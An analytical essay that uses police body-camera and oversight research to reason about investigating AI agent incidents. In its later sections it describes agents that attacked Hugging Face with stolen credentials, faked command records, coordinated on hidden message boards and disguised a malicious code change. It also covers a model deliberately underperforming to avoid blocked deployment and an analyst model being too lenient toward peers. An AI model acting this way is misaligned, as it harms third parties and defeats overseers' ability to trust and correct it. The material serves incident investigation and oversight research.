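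Force fell on the shifts without cameras too. Rialto had recorded 67 uses of force in the previous year, so half the shifts would normally have had about 33. The shifts without cameras had 17. Ariel and colleagues think officers learned to behave as though they were being watched and kept doing so on shifts without cameras. If so, cameras reduced force by more than half. The researchers accept that other explanations are possible, including a change in what officers chose to report.

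### A larger trial in Washington

Police in Washington, DC, ran a much bigger experiment in 2015 and 2016. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, report on 2,224 officers, of whom 1,189 received cameras and 1,035 did not. The researchers published their analysis plan before they had any results, which stopped them from picking whichever outcome looked best. Two teams then did the statistics separately.

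Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) found no significant effect on anything they measured, including force, complaints, arrests and court appearances. Their best estimate was that cameras added 74 uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87. Their *Supplementary Materials* give the rate for officers without cameras as 807, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 12 per cent and a rise of 30 per cent. That range rules out a halving like the one in Rialto, but not a modest reduction.

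These counts also came from officers' own reports. Officers with cameras may have reported minor force they would once have left out, which would hide a real reduction in force. Yokum and colleagues think a large hidden effect is implausible because the reported figures barely changed.

### Why the two trials differ

Because officers help each other, an officer without a camera often works beside one who is wearing one. In Washington, about a third of calls involved only officers with cameras, a third only officers without them, and a third both. If people behave better whenever any camera is present, the control group also benefits, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

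Control officers attended about half their calls with a colleague who wore a camera. If a camera reduces force by 20 per cent on any call where at least one officer wears one, the control officers' use of force would fall by about 10 per cent. Comparing them with the officers assigned cameras would then show a reduction of only about 11 per cent (0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89), little more than half the real effect.

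In some places, body cameras do seem to affect officers who don't wear them. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* describes a randomised trial in which control officers who worked in the same districts as officers with cameras received fewer complaints than officers in districts without cameras. If the same thing had happened in Washington, force and complaints should have fallen among officers both with and without cameras once the cameras arrived. Yokum and colleagues checked for this and found no change in either group.

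The Washington researchers tested other explanations for why body cameras had no detectable effect. The cameras had no detectable effect even at night, when fewer people are filming, which is evidence against the idea that bystanders' phones and street cameras were already influencing officers' behavior. Officers also used the cameras they were given, uploading about 665 videos a year each, against 14 for the control group. The researchers found no significant effect in any of Washington's seven police districts, which differed a good deal in how often officers used force, so it is less likely that the result reflects something unusual about the city.

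Rialto was a small department whose chief was running the experiment, and its officers may have been more convinced that somebody would watch the footage. Spillover can't explain Rialto's result, because officers who carried good habits into their unfilmed shifts would have made the difference between shifts smaller. Most likely, the cameras had some effect in Rialto and chance exaggerated it. Washington had 41 times as many officers and is the better guide to what an ordinary large department should expect.

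### When officers choose what to film

*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) combined ten other trials and found no overall reduction in force, which fell at some sites and rose at others. The trials covered 2,122 officers and used the Rialto method of randomly assigning shifts, but officers at many of the sites did not follow the rules on filming. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) therefore sorted the sites by what officers had actually done.

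| What officers did | Sites | Force on camera shifts compared with other shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filmed nearly everything on camera shifts and nothing on the others | 3 | 37 per cent lower |
| Chose when to film on camera shifts and filmed nothing on the others | 3 | 71 per cent higher |
| Chose when to film on both kinds of shift | 4 | No difference |

An officer who can choose when to record may switch the camera on only when an encounter is already going badly. Ariel and colleagues speculate that switching it on in front of an angry person makes things worse. They recommend filming every encounter and telling people so at the start.

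The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. Cameras were assigned to shifts at random, but the policy of letting officers choose when to film was not randomly assigned to police forces. A force whose officers follow filming rules may also supervise them better in other ways. The three strict sites had only 160 officers in total, and two of them had 22 and 23. Washington's officers also filmed as the rules required, but their use of force did not fall.

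### What the reviews add

*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) pooled 30 studies, including those in Rialto, in Washington and at the ten sites above. It found no clear effect on police use of force. Complaints fell by 17 per cent, a barely statistically significant drop. Nobody knows why they fell. Officers may have behaved better, or knowing that a video existed may have deterred people from complaining, including people with valid complaints.

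In the pooled results, officers with cameras faced 16 per cent more assaults and resistance, but the range was from 5 per cent fewer to 41 per cent more. The alarming result from the ten-site trials may therefore not hold generally. Lum and colleagues also found signs that cameras reduce force when officers have little choice over filming. This isn't independent support for Ariel's theory, because a third of their studies are the ones the theory came from. Lum and colleagues judged that the cameras had probably influenced the comparison group in 24 of the 30 studies, for instance because officers with and without cameras worked together.

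A newer review reaches much the same conclusion about force and a less certain one about complaints. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 American studies of attempts to reduce force or complaints. Ten examined cameras and the others covered reforms such as training and hiring rules, so the overall result isn't an estimate for cameras alone.

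| Trial or review | Change in force | 95 per cent range | Change in complaints | 95 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rialto | 52% lower | 79% lower to 10% higher | Too few to compare | |
| Washington | 9% higher | 12% lower to 30% higher | 20% higher | 8% lower to 49% higher |
| 2020 review, 30 camera studies | 7% lower | 20% lower to 8% higher | 17% lower | 30% to 1% lower |
| 2025 review, all reforms | 11% lower | 25% lower to 5% higher | 18% lower | 39% lower to 12% higher |

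Jefferys and colleagues did find a significant 31 per cent fall in force and complaints combined in the two studies where taking part was voluntary. Both studies were randomised, so the fall is unlikely to mean only that volunteers already behaved better. Perhaps cameras and training work on officers who want them to work. But this evidence comes from only two studies, and a police chief can't equip only the officers who volunteer. The review also found that researchers rarely check whether officers used a reform as intended, which makes it hard to tell why the same policy works in one city and fails in another.

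According to the College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras*, a review of 12 studies found that body cameras had no statistically significant effect on charges, convictions or guilty pleas. The effects looked larger in domestic violence cases, where footage of injuries or of a victim's first account might well matter most. But all the domestic violence studies used weaker designs, which tended to produce larger effects.

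Most of the 12 studies also couldn't show whether officers had recorded the incident or whether prosecutors had used the footage. If a study found no effect, the reason could be that the footage didn't exist or that nobody watched it.

### Complaints in Chicago

Investigators drop many complaints against officers because the only evidence is one person's word against another's. In Chicago, only 2.1 per cent of complaints filed between 2010 and 2016 led to discipline, according to Route Fifty's *The concrete effects of body cameras on police accountability* (2021). The rate was about a third lower for Black complainants. The article discusses a then-recent study of whether body-camera footage changes these outcomes.

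*Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) uses the staggered introduction of cameras across Chicago's 22 police districts to estimate their effect on complaint investigations. Once a district had cameras, investigators dismissed significantly fewer complaints as "not sustained", meaning they lacked the evidence to decide. They also sustained significantly more complaints, meaning they had enough evidence to discipline the officer. Racial differences in the "not sustained" category faded. The journal version, *The Effect of Body-Worn Cameras on the Adjudication of Citizen Complaints* (2023), covers complaints from 2013 to 2020.

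The method compares changes rather than levels. Suppose two districts each dismiss 50 per cent of complaints for lack of evidence. After one gets cameras, its rate falls to 35 per cent, while the rate in the other, which is still waiting for cameras, falls to 45 per cent. Something other than cameras presumably caused the second district's 5-point fall, so the researchers would credit cameras with only 10 points of the first district's 15-point fall.

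The design controls for changes that affected the whole city equally, such as the new civilian agency that took over many investigations in 2017, but not for changes that reached particular districts at the same time as the cameras, such as a new commander who took complaints more seriously. This makes it weaker than a randomised trial.

Cameras may also change which complaints people make. Suppose investigators sustain 5 complaints out of 100. If people don't file 17 of the weak ones because they know there is a video, investigators will sustain 5 out of 83. The rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent even though nobody has learned anything from the footage. This could explain a small increase but hardly a large one.

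Washington assigned cameras to officers at random, so its trial is a partial check on Chicago's results. Officers with cameras had 44 per cent more sustained complaints and 17 per cent fewer that ended for insufficient facts. Both differences are in the same direction as Chicago's, but neither is statistically significant. The estimate for sustained complaints is consistent with anything from 28 per cent fewer to more than twice as many. Complaints were too rare for even this trial to settle the question, and when officers with and without cameras went to the same call, the cameras may have filmed both.

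It is still reasonable to think the Chicago effect is real, because footage can break a deadlock between two witnesses without changing anyone's behaviour. The study shows that investigators reached more decisions, but not that more decisions were correct.

### Disagreement about the same video

In March 2001, a police officer in Georgia tried to stop 19-year-old Victor Harris for speeding. Harris fled, and after about six minutes Deputy Timothy Scott rammed Harris's car off the road. The crash left Harris paralysed. He sued, saying he had kept control of the car and posed little danger to anyone. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court watched the dashboard video and ruled eight to one for Scott, without a trial. The majority thought no reasonable jury could believe Harris after seeing the video, but Justice John Paul Stevens, who had also watched it, thought a jury should decide.

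Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the video to about 1,350 Americans for *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). Roughly three-quarters agreed with the Court that the threat from Harris justified deadly force. But Black, low-income, and liberal viewers were more likely to side with Harris. They tended to see less danger in his driving and to blame the police for continuing the chase. Kahan and his colleagues argue that judges shouldn't call a view unreasonable when it is common in an identifiable part of the population.

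Some of this disagreement was surely about values. Two people can agree on how fast Harris was going but disagree about whether stopping him was worth the risk of killing him. That makes the problem harder, because a second camera or a sharper picture wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

The position of the camera also affects how viewers judge intent. A body camera points away from the officer who wears it, so viewers see the other person's face and hands but little of the officer. Broderick Turner and colleagues ran eight experiments with 2,119 people for *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (2019). Some people watched an event from a body camera and others watched the same event from a dashboard camera. Those who saw the body-camera version judged the wearer's actions less intentional, partly because the wearer was less visible. The effect appeared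 with both staged scenes and real police videos.

A defence lawyer would probably prefer the body-camera video, and a prosecutor the other video. The experiments don't show which gives the more accurate impression, because there is no independent measure of how intentional an act really was. An investigator who has both recordings should watch both, and one who has only body-camera footage should remember that it leaves out the officer wearing the camera.

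Playback speed has a similar effect. Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse (2016), in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, showed people surveillance footage of a killing and replays of violent tackles in American football. People who watched in slow motion thought the act was more intentional than those who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had more time to think. Showing them both speeds reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A reviewer may have to slow a video down to see what was in someone's hand, but slowing down the two seconds before a shooting will also make it easier to imagine that the officer had time to choose.

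### Statements before watching

Police forces disagree about whether officers should see the footage before they explain what they did. The Police Executive Research Forum now wants officers to give their account first, but in 2015 Los Angeles told officers to review the video before investigators interviewed them about a serious use of force.

Police unions and their lawyers make a fair case for letting officers watch the footage before giving an account. Stress distorts memory, and almost any honest account will differ from the video somewhere. A hostile lawyer can then present an officer's mistake about the number of shots as a lie. The College of Policing mentions a review suggesting that footage could support officers' memory after a traumatic event, though the review did not test the idea. An officer who has seen the video will usually describe what happened more accurately.

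Investigators already have the video. They need the officer to tell them what he noticed and believed at the time, which the video can't show. The law judges force by what a reasonable officer would have done with that knowledge. Suppose an officer shoots a man who was holding a phone. Before watching the footage, the officer says he saw something silver in the man's right hand. The footage shows a black phone in his left. The officer's account is wrong, but it is useful evidence of what he was reacting to. If he had watched first, he might have described a black object in the left hand, and nobody could have told whether he saw it during the shooting or only in the footage.

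An officer's memory of an event can change without any dishonesty on his part. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, students watched a film of a car crash and were asked how fast the cars were going when they either "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, 32 per cent of the "smashed into" group remembered seeing broken glass, compared with 14 per cent of the "hit" group, though the film showed none. Rewatching a whole event on footage from his own chest camera probably affects an officer's memory more than a single verb affected the students'.

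Letting officers watch the video before giving a statement also raises a question of fairness. Police usually don't let suspects or bystanders do this, and they have good reason not to.

The Forum's order seems the best available option, with investigators keeping both the first account and any later clarifications. But it depends on investigators and lawyers accepting ordinary differences between the two. If departments discipline officers for every discrepancy, officers will say as little as possible in their first account.

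### Reading an AI transcript

The Chicago study is the most encouraging of these for AI. A developer can justify logging if it lets investigators decide cases they would otherwise have to abandon, even without showing that it makes agents behave better. The many entries in the Agent Incident Registry with no information on safeguards are roughly equivalent to Chicago's "not sustained" complaints.

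A transcript has the same weakness as body-camera footage because it shows events from the agent's point of view. Someone who reads a thousand steps of an agent's reasoning may start to share its assumptions, much as Anthropic's monitors did in the Mythos 5 incident. The victim's server logs can provide an outside view, as a dashboard camera does, because they record what the agent did without its explanation.

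Readers of transcripts will disagree too, as OpenAI and METR did about the main motive of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Investigators should have at least two readers sort the same sample independently, and publish how often they agreed. They should also adjust for agreement that could occur by chance. Suppose two readers each label 60 of 100 agents as mainly interested in the scorer and the rest as mainly interested in answers. They would agree on about 52 agents even if they assigned the labels at random (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). If they agree on 80, that is 28 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 48, or 58 per cent. This level of agreement is respectable, but a weak basis for a firm statement about motive.

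The argument about statements applies directly to a company's staff. Engineers who were on call should write down what they saw and believed before they read the logs or anyone else's report. It may be too late to do this for OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its test run, because the company published its account of the incident in August and the people involved have very likely read it.

Interviewing an officer before he watches the footage can protect his memory of the shooting, but this practice applies much less well to an AI model. A fresh copy of the model normally has no memory of the run, so any explanation it gives, however intelligent, is an outsider's reading of the transcript rather than testimony. The transcript may also contain reasoning from the time of the act, which no body camera can record, though investigators still have to work out how far to trust it.

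The research on deterrence doesn't apply to AI agents either, because it depends on people worrying about embarrassment and punishment. Some agents do react when they expect their records to be read, but those in the Hugging Face case tried to fool the scorer they expected.

A developer could test how agents respond to being observed with much better controls than anyone has had in studying the police. It could run the same task 1,000 times with a notice that someone will read the transcript and 1,000 times without, then compare how often the agents break the rules. If each run started with no memory of the others, the agents would carry no habits between runs, unlike the officers in Rialto. But the developer would also have to prevent communication between runs, because agents that found a shared message board could tell one another about the notice.

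## Working out why an AI system acted as it did

Two people can read the same complete transcript and still disagree about why the agent acted as it did, so investigators have to treat each explanation as a hypothesis that evidence could refute. They build a timeline, find the points where the agent could have acted differently, list the competing explanations for each choice, and test them.

### Timelines and decision points

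A timeline should include what the agent read as well as what it did, because an agent can't react to a message it hasn't seen. In the Hugging Face case, knowing who had written and read each message helped METR distinguish ideas that had spread between agents from ideas that several agents came up with independently.

On the evening of July 9, for example, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the shared message board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent set one up. METR believes the second agent had the idea independently, because its chain of thought described the mailbox as a new convention. The timing alone would have suggested copying. The agent that founded the main board didn't know about an earlier board either. Deleting a message board won't prevent much if agents keep inventing new ones.

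Most steps in a transcript are routine, but some are decision points, where the agent had a real alternative and enough information to choose it. One agent in the attack found a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided that using the key that way would be unethical and outside its task, so it held back, but it kept using stolen credentials. Investigators have to explain both choices. Because the agent held back with the key, they can rule out that it had no idea it was doing anything wrong, and also that it was willing to do anything.

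### Three kinds of cause in the Hugging Face attack

Ezell and colleagues adapt their three kinds of cause from the methods aviation investigators use for human error. System and contextual factors can both lead to cognitive errors, which are the most immediate cause of the harm.

They divide cognitive errors into four types and illustrate them with an agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists (observation) or fail to realise that subscribers need repeat billing (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or choose the right plan but forget to handle errors (execution).

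The table applies the framework to the attack on Hugging Face. The tests in the last column are suggestions, and nobody appears to have published results from any of them.

| Suspected cause | Kind | Evidence so far | A test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training rewarded cheating and probing | System | Both increased during training | Give the same tasks to copies saved earlier in training |
| The test lacked the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get | System | Adding them greatly reduced break-ins in a later experiment | Add the instructions and the software separately |
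| Some tasks were impossible | Contextual | Agents on the board mostly discussed tasks no model had solved | Secretly break some solvable tasks |
| Other agents encouraged the attack | Contextual | Nearly all established users of the board joined in | Run the same agent with an empty board |
| Agents wrongly expected a scorer to read their transcripts | Cognitive: understanding | They wrote about it constantly | Tell them exactly how scoring works |
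| Agents continued after recognising that the attack was out of bounds | Cognitive: decision-making | Several wrote this down | Resume the run from that step many times |

An action can have more than one of these causes. For example, an agent may have looked for help because its task was impossible, and its training may have made it more likely to accept the help it found.

By OpenAI's count, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). The impossibility of the tasks may explain this, but agents with unsolved tasks probably also worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the board. Investigators could separate the two causes by making randomly chosen solvable tasks impossible and giving every agent the same budget.

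ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, yet models have solved all but 22 per cent of the tasks. Unless the estimate is too high, models presumably solved some of the tasks in unintended ways.

Telling agents how the scoring works could also help to settle the disagreement between OpenAI and METR over motive. Suppose agents were told every detail of a scorer that really did check their transcripts. They would then have much less reason to attack Hugging Face if their main aim had been to learn about the scorer, but as much reason as before if they had wanted solutions to their tasks.

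### What a chain of thought can prove

The quickest way to look for an agent's motive is to read its reasoning. Researchers have tested how far to trust that reasoning by giving a model a reason for acting that they control and checking whether it appears there.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the model's explanation left out the real cause of its answer. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of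 the time.

These are old models, and the hints were simple enough to use without writing anything down. When METR ran a similar experiment later in 2025 with clues that took some working out, the models nearly always wrote about them. Planning a break-in over thousands of steps without leaving a trace in its reasoning would be much harder for an agent than silently following a hint. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also found in 2025 that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of its cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent.

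Training can remove this advantage. Ezell and colleagues also cite the same research's finding that models penalised for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide it. Investigators should therefore ask the developer whether anything in training rewarded or punished the chain of thought. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought.

Models also seem to be bad at deliberately controlling what they write in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions about how to write, such as avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 61.9 per cent of the time in its final answers but only 2.7 per cent of the time in its reasoning. This makes deliberate concealment less of a worry, but a model can mislead readers without trying to, as Mythos 5 apparently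 did when it kept writing that its target was simulated.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably fairly candid in their reasoning. They worked hard to fake the record of their actions, but METR searched their reasoning for passages written to fool the scorer and found none, and one agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

A chain of thought is more like a remark overheard during the shooting than an officer's later statement. It is most useful when it counts against the agent. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which is strong evidence that it knew the limits of its task. The absence of a thought is much weaker evidence. METR found little reasoning about hiding from humans, but that doesn't prove that the agents did not intend to hide.

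Motives that flatter the agent need the most checking. Many of the agents that risked their own tasks to help their peers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because the correct flag already appeared in their transcripts. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned. By contrast, the agent that first proposed rigging a script to report on the scorer deleted its own script minutes before submitting, because it didn't want to endanger its result. Investigators could compare how often agents volunteered when they thought they could still pass and when they thought they couldn't. If only agents that expected to fail volunteered, they risked very little by helping.

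### Rerunning the agent

Unlike police reviewers, who can't rerun a shooting, investigators can rerun an AI agent. They can repeat the whole task, or load the agent's full context from just before a decision and let it continue from there. The second method takes less computation and isolates a single choice, but it can't show how the agent reached that point.

Suppose a warehouse company asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes the only backups without asking anyone. The company's standing instructions include the sentence "Do not interrupt staff with questions." Investigators suspect that this sentence contributed to the deletion, so they run the task 60 times with it and 60 times with a harmless sentence of the same length in its place.

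| Version | Runs | Backups deleted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the suspect sentence | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| With the harmless sentence | 60 | 6 | 10% |

The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/60 + 0.1 × 0.9/60), or about 7 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 6 to 34 points. The sentence very probably makes deletion more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side of the estimate would take about 460 runs of each version.

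The agent still deleted the backups in one run in ten without the sentence, so the sentence isn't the whole explanation. If the sentence never prevents a deletion, it accounts for about 12 of the 18 deletions, which gives a two-thirds chance that the original deletion would not have happened without it. With so few runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 85 per cent. The company should remove the sentence and also take away the agent's permission to delete backups.

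Investigators who test many possible causes can mistake a chance result for a real one. If they test 20 sentences that had no effect on the system's action, they should expect about one to appear to have an effect at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They should repeat any positive result with fresh runs before reporting it.

OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind after the attack. It measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, first with the simple instructions OpenAI uses for research tests and then with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't name the model it tested. Because it changed the instructions and the software together, the result doesn't show which one lowered the rate. The result also doesn't prove that their absence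 caused the attack, because a measure can reduce a behavior without its absence being the cause of that behavior.

A dispute about o3, an older OpenAI model, shows that such results can be hard to interpret. In a test where a high score could have kept it from being deployed, o3 deliberately did badly at maths. *Why did my model do that* describes two changes that made the user's wishes clearer without telling o3 to do its best. After either change, o3 stopped underperforming, which suggests that it had misunderstood what the user wanted. A critic replied that models often convince themselves that the user wants whatever they are about to do. On that view, o3 still had its motive for underperforming after the changes, but could no longer convince itself that the user wanted it to.

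Both explanations predict the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. A more useful experiment would leave the user's wishes unclear and remove the threat to deployment. If o3 still scored badly, confusion would be the better explanation, but if its score recovered, it had probably been trying to get deployed.

### When a rerun isn't possible, or isn't convincing

The simplest obstacle is that the model may be unavailable. METR couldn't rerun the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but results from it may not apply to the research model.

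The setting in which the agent acted may also no longer exist. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research environment, and Hugging Face has revoked the stolen credentials. Investigators could still show an agent a saved copy of the message board as it stood when the original agent found it, but no other agents would be there to answer its questions or press it to keep a promise, as agents did in July.

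Reruns can easily miss rare behaviour. If one agent in 1,000 would attack another company, there is a 94 per cent chance that 60 reruns will show no attack, yet a developer that launches 20,000 agents should expect about 20. Investigators who find nothing in 60 runs can conclude only that the rate is probably below 5 per cent. Starting each rerun from a late decision point would produce more cases to study, but would reveal little about how often agents reach that point.

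A model may also notice that it is in a reconstruction, perhaps because a web page has the wrong date or a server replies suspiciously fast, and behave better or worse than it did in the original. Investigators can check for this by showing fresh copies of the model 100 excerpts, half from the original run and half from the reconstruction, and asking them to identify the source of each. The reconstruction is convincing if the copies get about 50 right, which is what guessing would produce. If they get 85 right, good behavior in the reconstruction is very little evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

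### What training data would add

Rerunning a model can show what triggers a behaviour, but not how the model learned it. METR published a proposal for root-cause investigations on July 28, 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

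OpenAI's search of its own training records shows what outsiders might find. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that its "updated" time showed a particular date and hour. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. It received a reward, which unintentionally encouraged it to break through controls when a task couldn't be done properly.

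OpenAI also disclosed that the research model had trained during a period when agents were already using Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet. The model may therefore have learned to do this in training instead of inventing it in July. Developers usually save copies of a model as training progresses. Investigators could run copies from before and after that period through the same test and compare how often they try to contact other agents.

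Even a large difference wouldn't show which lesson caused it, because the model was learning many other things in those weeks. METR suggests looking for the cause with ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour changes. These tests come closest to proof, but repeating a large training run would be very expensive. Developers could start with a smaller model or repeat only the last part of the training, though the result might not carry over to the full training run.

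### Reading 1,300 transcripts

All of this depends on someone having read the evidence. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face case, often many millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. If each transcript were five million tokens long, together they would contain 6.5 billion tokens, or about 4.9 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 325,000 hours to read them, or more than 160 years of full-time work.

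A person would need 250 hours to read a single transcript of that length. METR's three investigators couldn't have finished one between them in their six days at OpenAI, even if they had each read for 12 hours a day. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, GPT-5.6 Sol could process the whole set in about 16 minutes.

METR used Sol to search the full set 12 times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or attacking Hugging Face. Sol read each transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of Sol then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote a summary. The investigators read the summaries and some of the original passages, so they mostly saw material that Sol had selected. Sol's analysis alone came to more than 1,000 pages.

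The investigators caught several errors, some of them late. One copy of Sol left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. Another search found 96 transcripts with faked commands but missed the commands faked by the agent that had founded the message board.

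Some results depended heavily on the wording of the question, so they mean little without the definitions used. At least 20 per cent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50 per cent.

Sol was also too forgiving. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". The copy of Sol that reported this didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When METR asked another copy to review the case, it replied that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the code's owner might have approved it too. But the other agents had no authority to approve anything.

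METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR never caught Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Sol had taken part in the attack, and reading hundreds of transcripts in which agents help each other cheat might have made it more inclined to cover for them. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But no group of people had enough time, so the realistic alternative is an AI analyst whose work is better checked.

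### Checking the AI analyst

Investigators can measure what an AI analyst misses by planting cases they already know about. Suppose they edit 50 transcripts to include faked commands, some obvious and some subtle, and the analyst finds 40, or 80 per cent. They also check by hand a sample of the cases it flags in unedited transcripts, and 95 per cent are correct. If it reports 96 unedited transcripts with faked commands, about 91 are real, and the estimated true total is about 114 (91 ÷ 0.8). The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones, and real agents may have faked commands in ways the investigators never thought of.

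People should also read some passages that the analyst didn't choose. One person could read 200 random excerpts of 3,000 words each in about 40 hours. This would show whether the summaries give a fair picture of ordinary behaviour, though it won't uncover a rare event.

Every quotation should come with its exact position in the transcript, so that a simple program can confirm that the quotation appears there. This would catch invented quotations, but not misleading summaries of real ones.

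A second analyst should come from a different model family, preferably one that had no part in the incident. If a developer refuses to send its transcripts to a competitor, investigators could run an open-weight model on the developer's own premises. Two models can still make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Investigators could check for overly charitable readings by having the analyst judge each serious action twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once with only its commands and their results. For the malicious code change, an analyst that saw only the commands and results would have found stolen credentials, harmful code and a false description. If the analyst judged the action deceptive without the reasoning but acceptable with it, a person should read that part of the transcript.

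## Whether independent investigators reach different findings

An AI analyst that reads enough of an agent's reasoning may start to see events as the agent did. People who repeatedly investigate the same organisation run a similar risk of capture, which rarely involves bribery. They may rely on the organisation to provide and explain documents. It may fund them, and they may have worked there or hope to. If the organisation can deny them future access, they also have a reason to write a gentler report.

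The criminologist Tim Prenzler tested this theory in 2000 on the Criminal Justice Commission, which the Australian state of Queensland had set up to oversee its police after a corruption scandal. He reviewed reports on the major issues between the commission and the police, and found some zealous enforcement but more indecision and inaction. The commission helped police managers run the force, joined police in operations against organised crime and borrowed officers as investigators, all of which exposed it to capture. Audits suggested that many complaints were dropped because police took part in investigating them.

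Even so, Prenzler couldn't confirm that the police had captured the commission. The commission's legalistic culture and poor quality control might also explain its weakness. You can't tell from a lenient finding alone whether the investigator was captured, incompetent or right.

Prenzler later wrote that inquiries had often found that oversight agencies lacked the powers or resources to counteract bias. He thought only Northern Ireland's system was substantially independent. There, a Police Ombudsman separate from the police investigates a large share of cases.

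### Comparing complaint outcomes

The obvious test is to compare complaints that police decide alone with complaints that civilians investigate or review. Matthew Hickman made a similar comparison in a 2006 report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, using complaints about force at large city departments in 2002. Departments with a civilian review board sustained 6 per cent of complaints, compared with 11 per cent at departments without one, which makes civilians look more lenient than the police.

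But departments with boards also received more complaints, 11.9 per 100 officers against 6.6 in departments without them. Multiplying each complaint rate by the share of complaints sustained gives about 0.7 sustained complaints per 100 officers in both groups. The boards may have encouraged people to file weaker complaints, or cities with worse policing may have been more likely to create boards. William Terrill and Jason Ingram compared eight American cities in 2016 and found that complaints were more likely to be sustained where civilians reviewed internal affairs decisions. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the reviewers from the differences between the cities.

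Rosenthal, who once ran British Columbia's agency for investigating police, argues that each place's choice of oversight model depends on its political and social history, so cities don't adopt civilian oversight at random. Civilians and police can also handle different kinds of cases. Prenzler and Ronken (2001), in *Models of police oversight*, see a large role for police in mediating complaints, even under the strongest civilian model. Comparing civilian and police results makes little sense if civilians investigate complaints of beatings while police mediate complaints of rudeness.

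A city could solve this by randomly assigning similar complaints to internal or civilian investigators. Changes in state law offer a weaker test. *Liability Issues for Failing to Investigate Use of Force* (Ross, 2025) lists 16 states that have reformed force investigations, some by requiring an outside agency to conduct them. Researchers could compare outcomes before and after each change with outcomes in states that hadn't yet changed their laws, as the Chicago study did with body cameras.

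### The Maryland audit

Maryland came closer to a fair test by giving outsiders the same files. David Fowler, its former chief medical examiner, had testified at Derek Chauvin's trial that the manner of George Floyd's death was "undetermined", not homicide. More than 450 medical experts signed a letter asking for a review of deaths in custody during Fowler's tenure, and the state commissioned one.

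The designers started with 1,313 deaths in custody between 2003 and 2019 and selected 87 in which someone collapsed or died unexpectedly during or soon after restraint (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, 2025). The state then hired 12 forensic pathologists, five of whom practised abroad, after excluding applicants with conflicts of interest such as ties to Fowler or his office.

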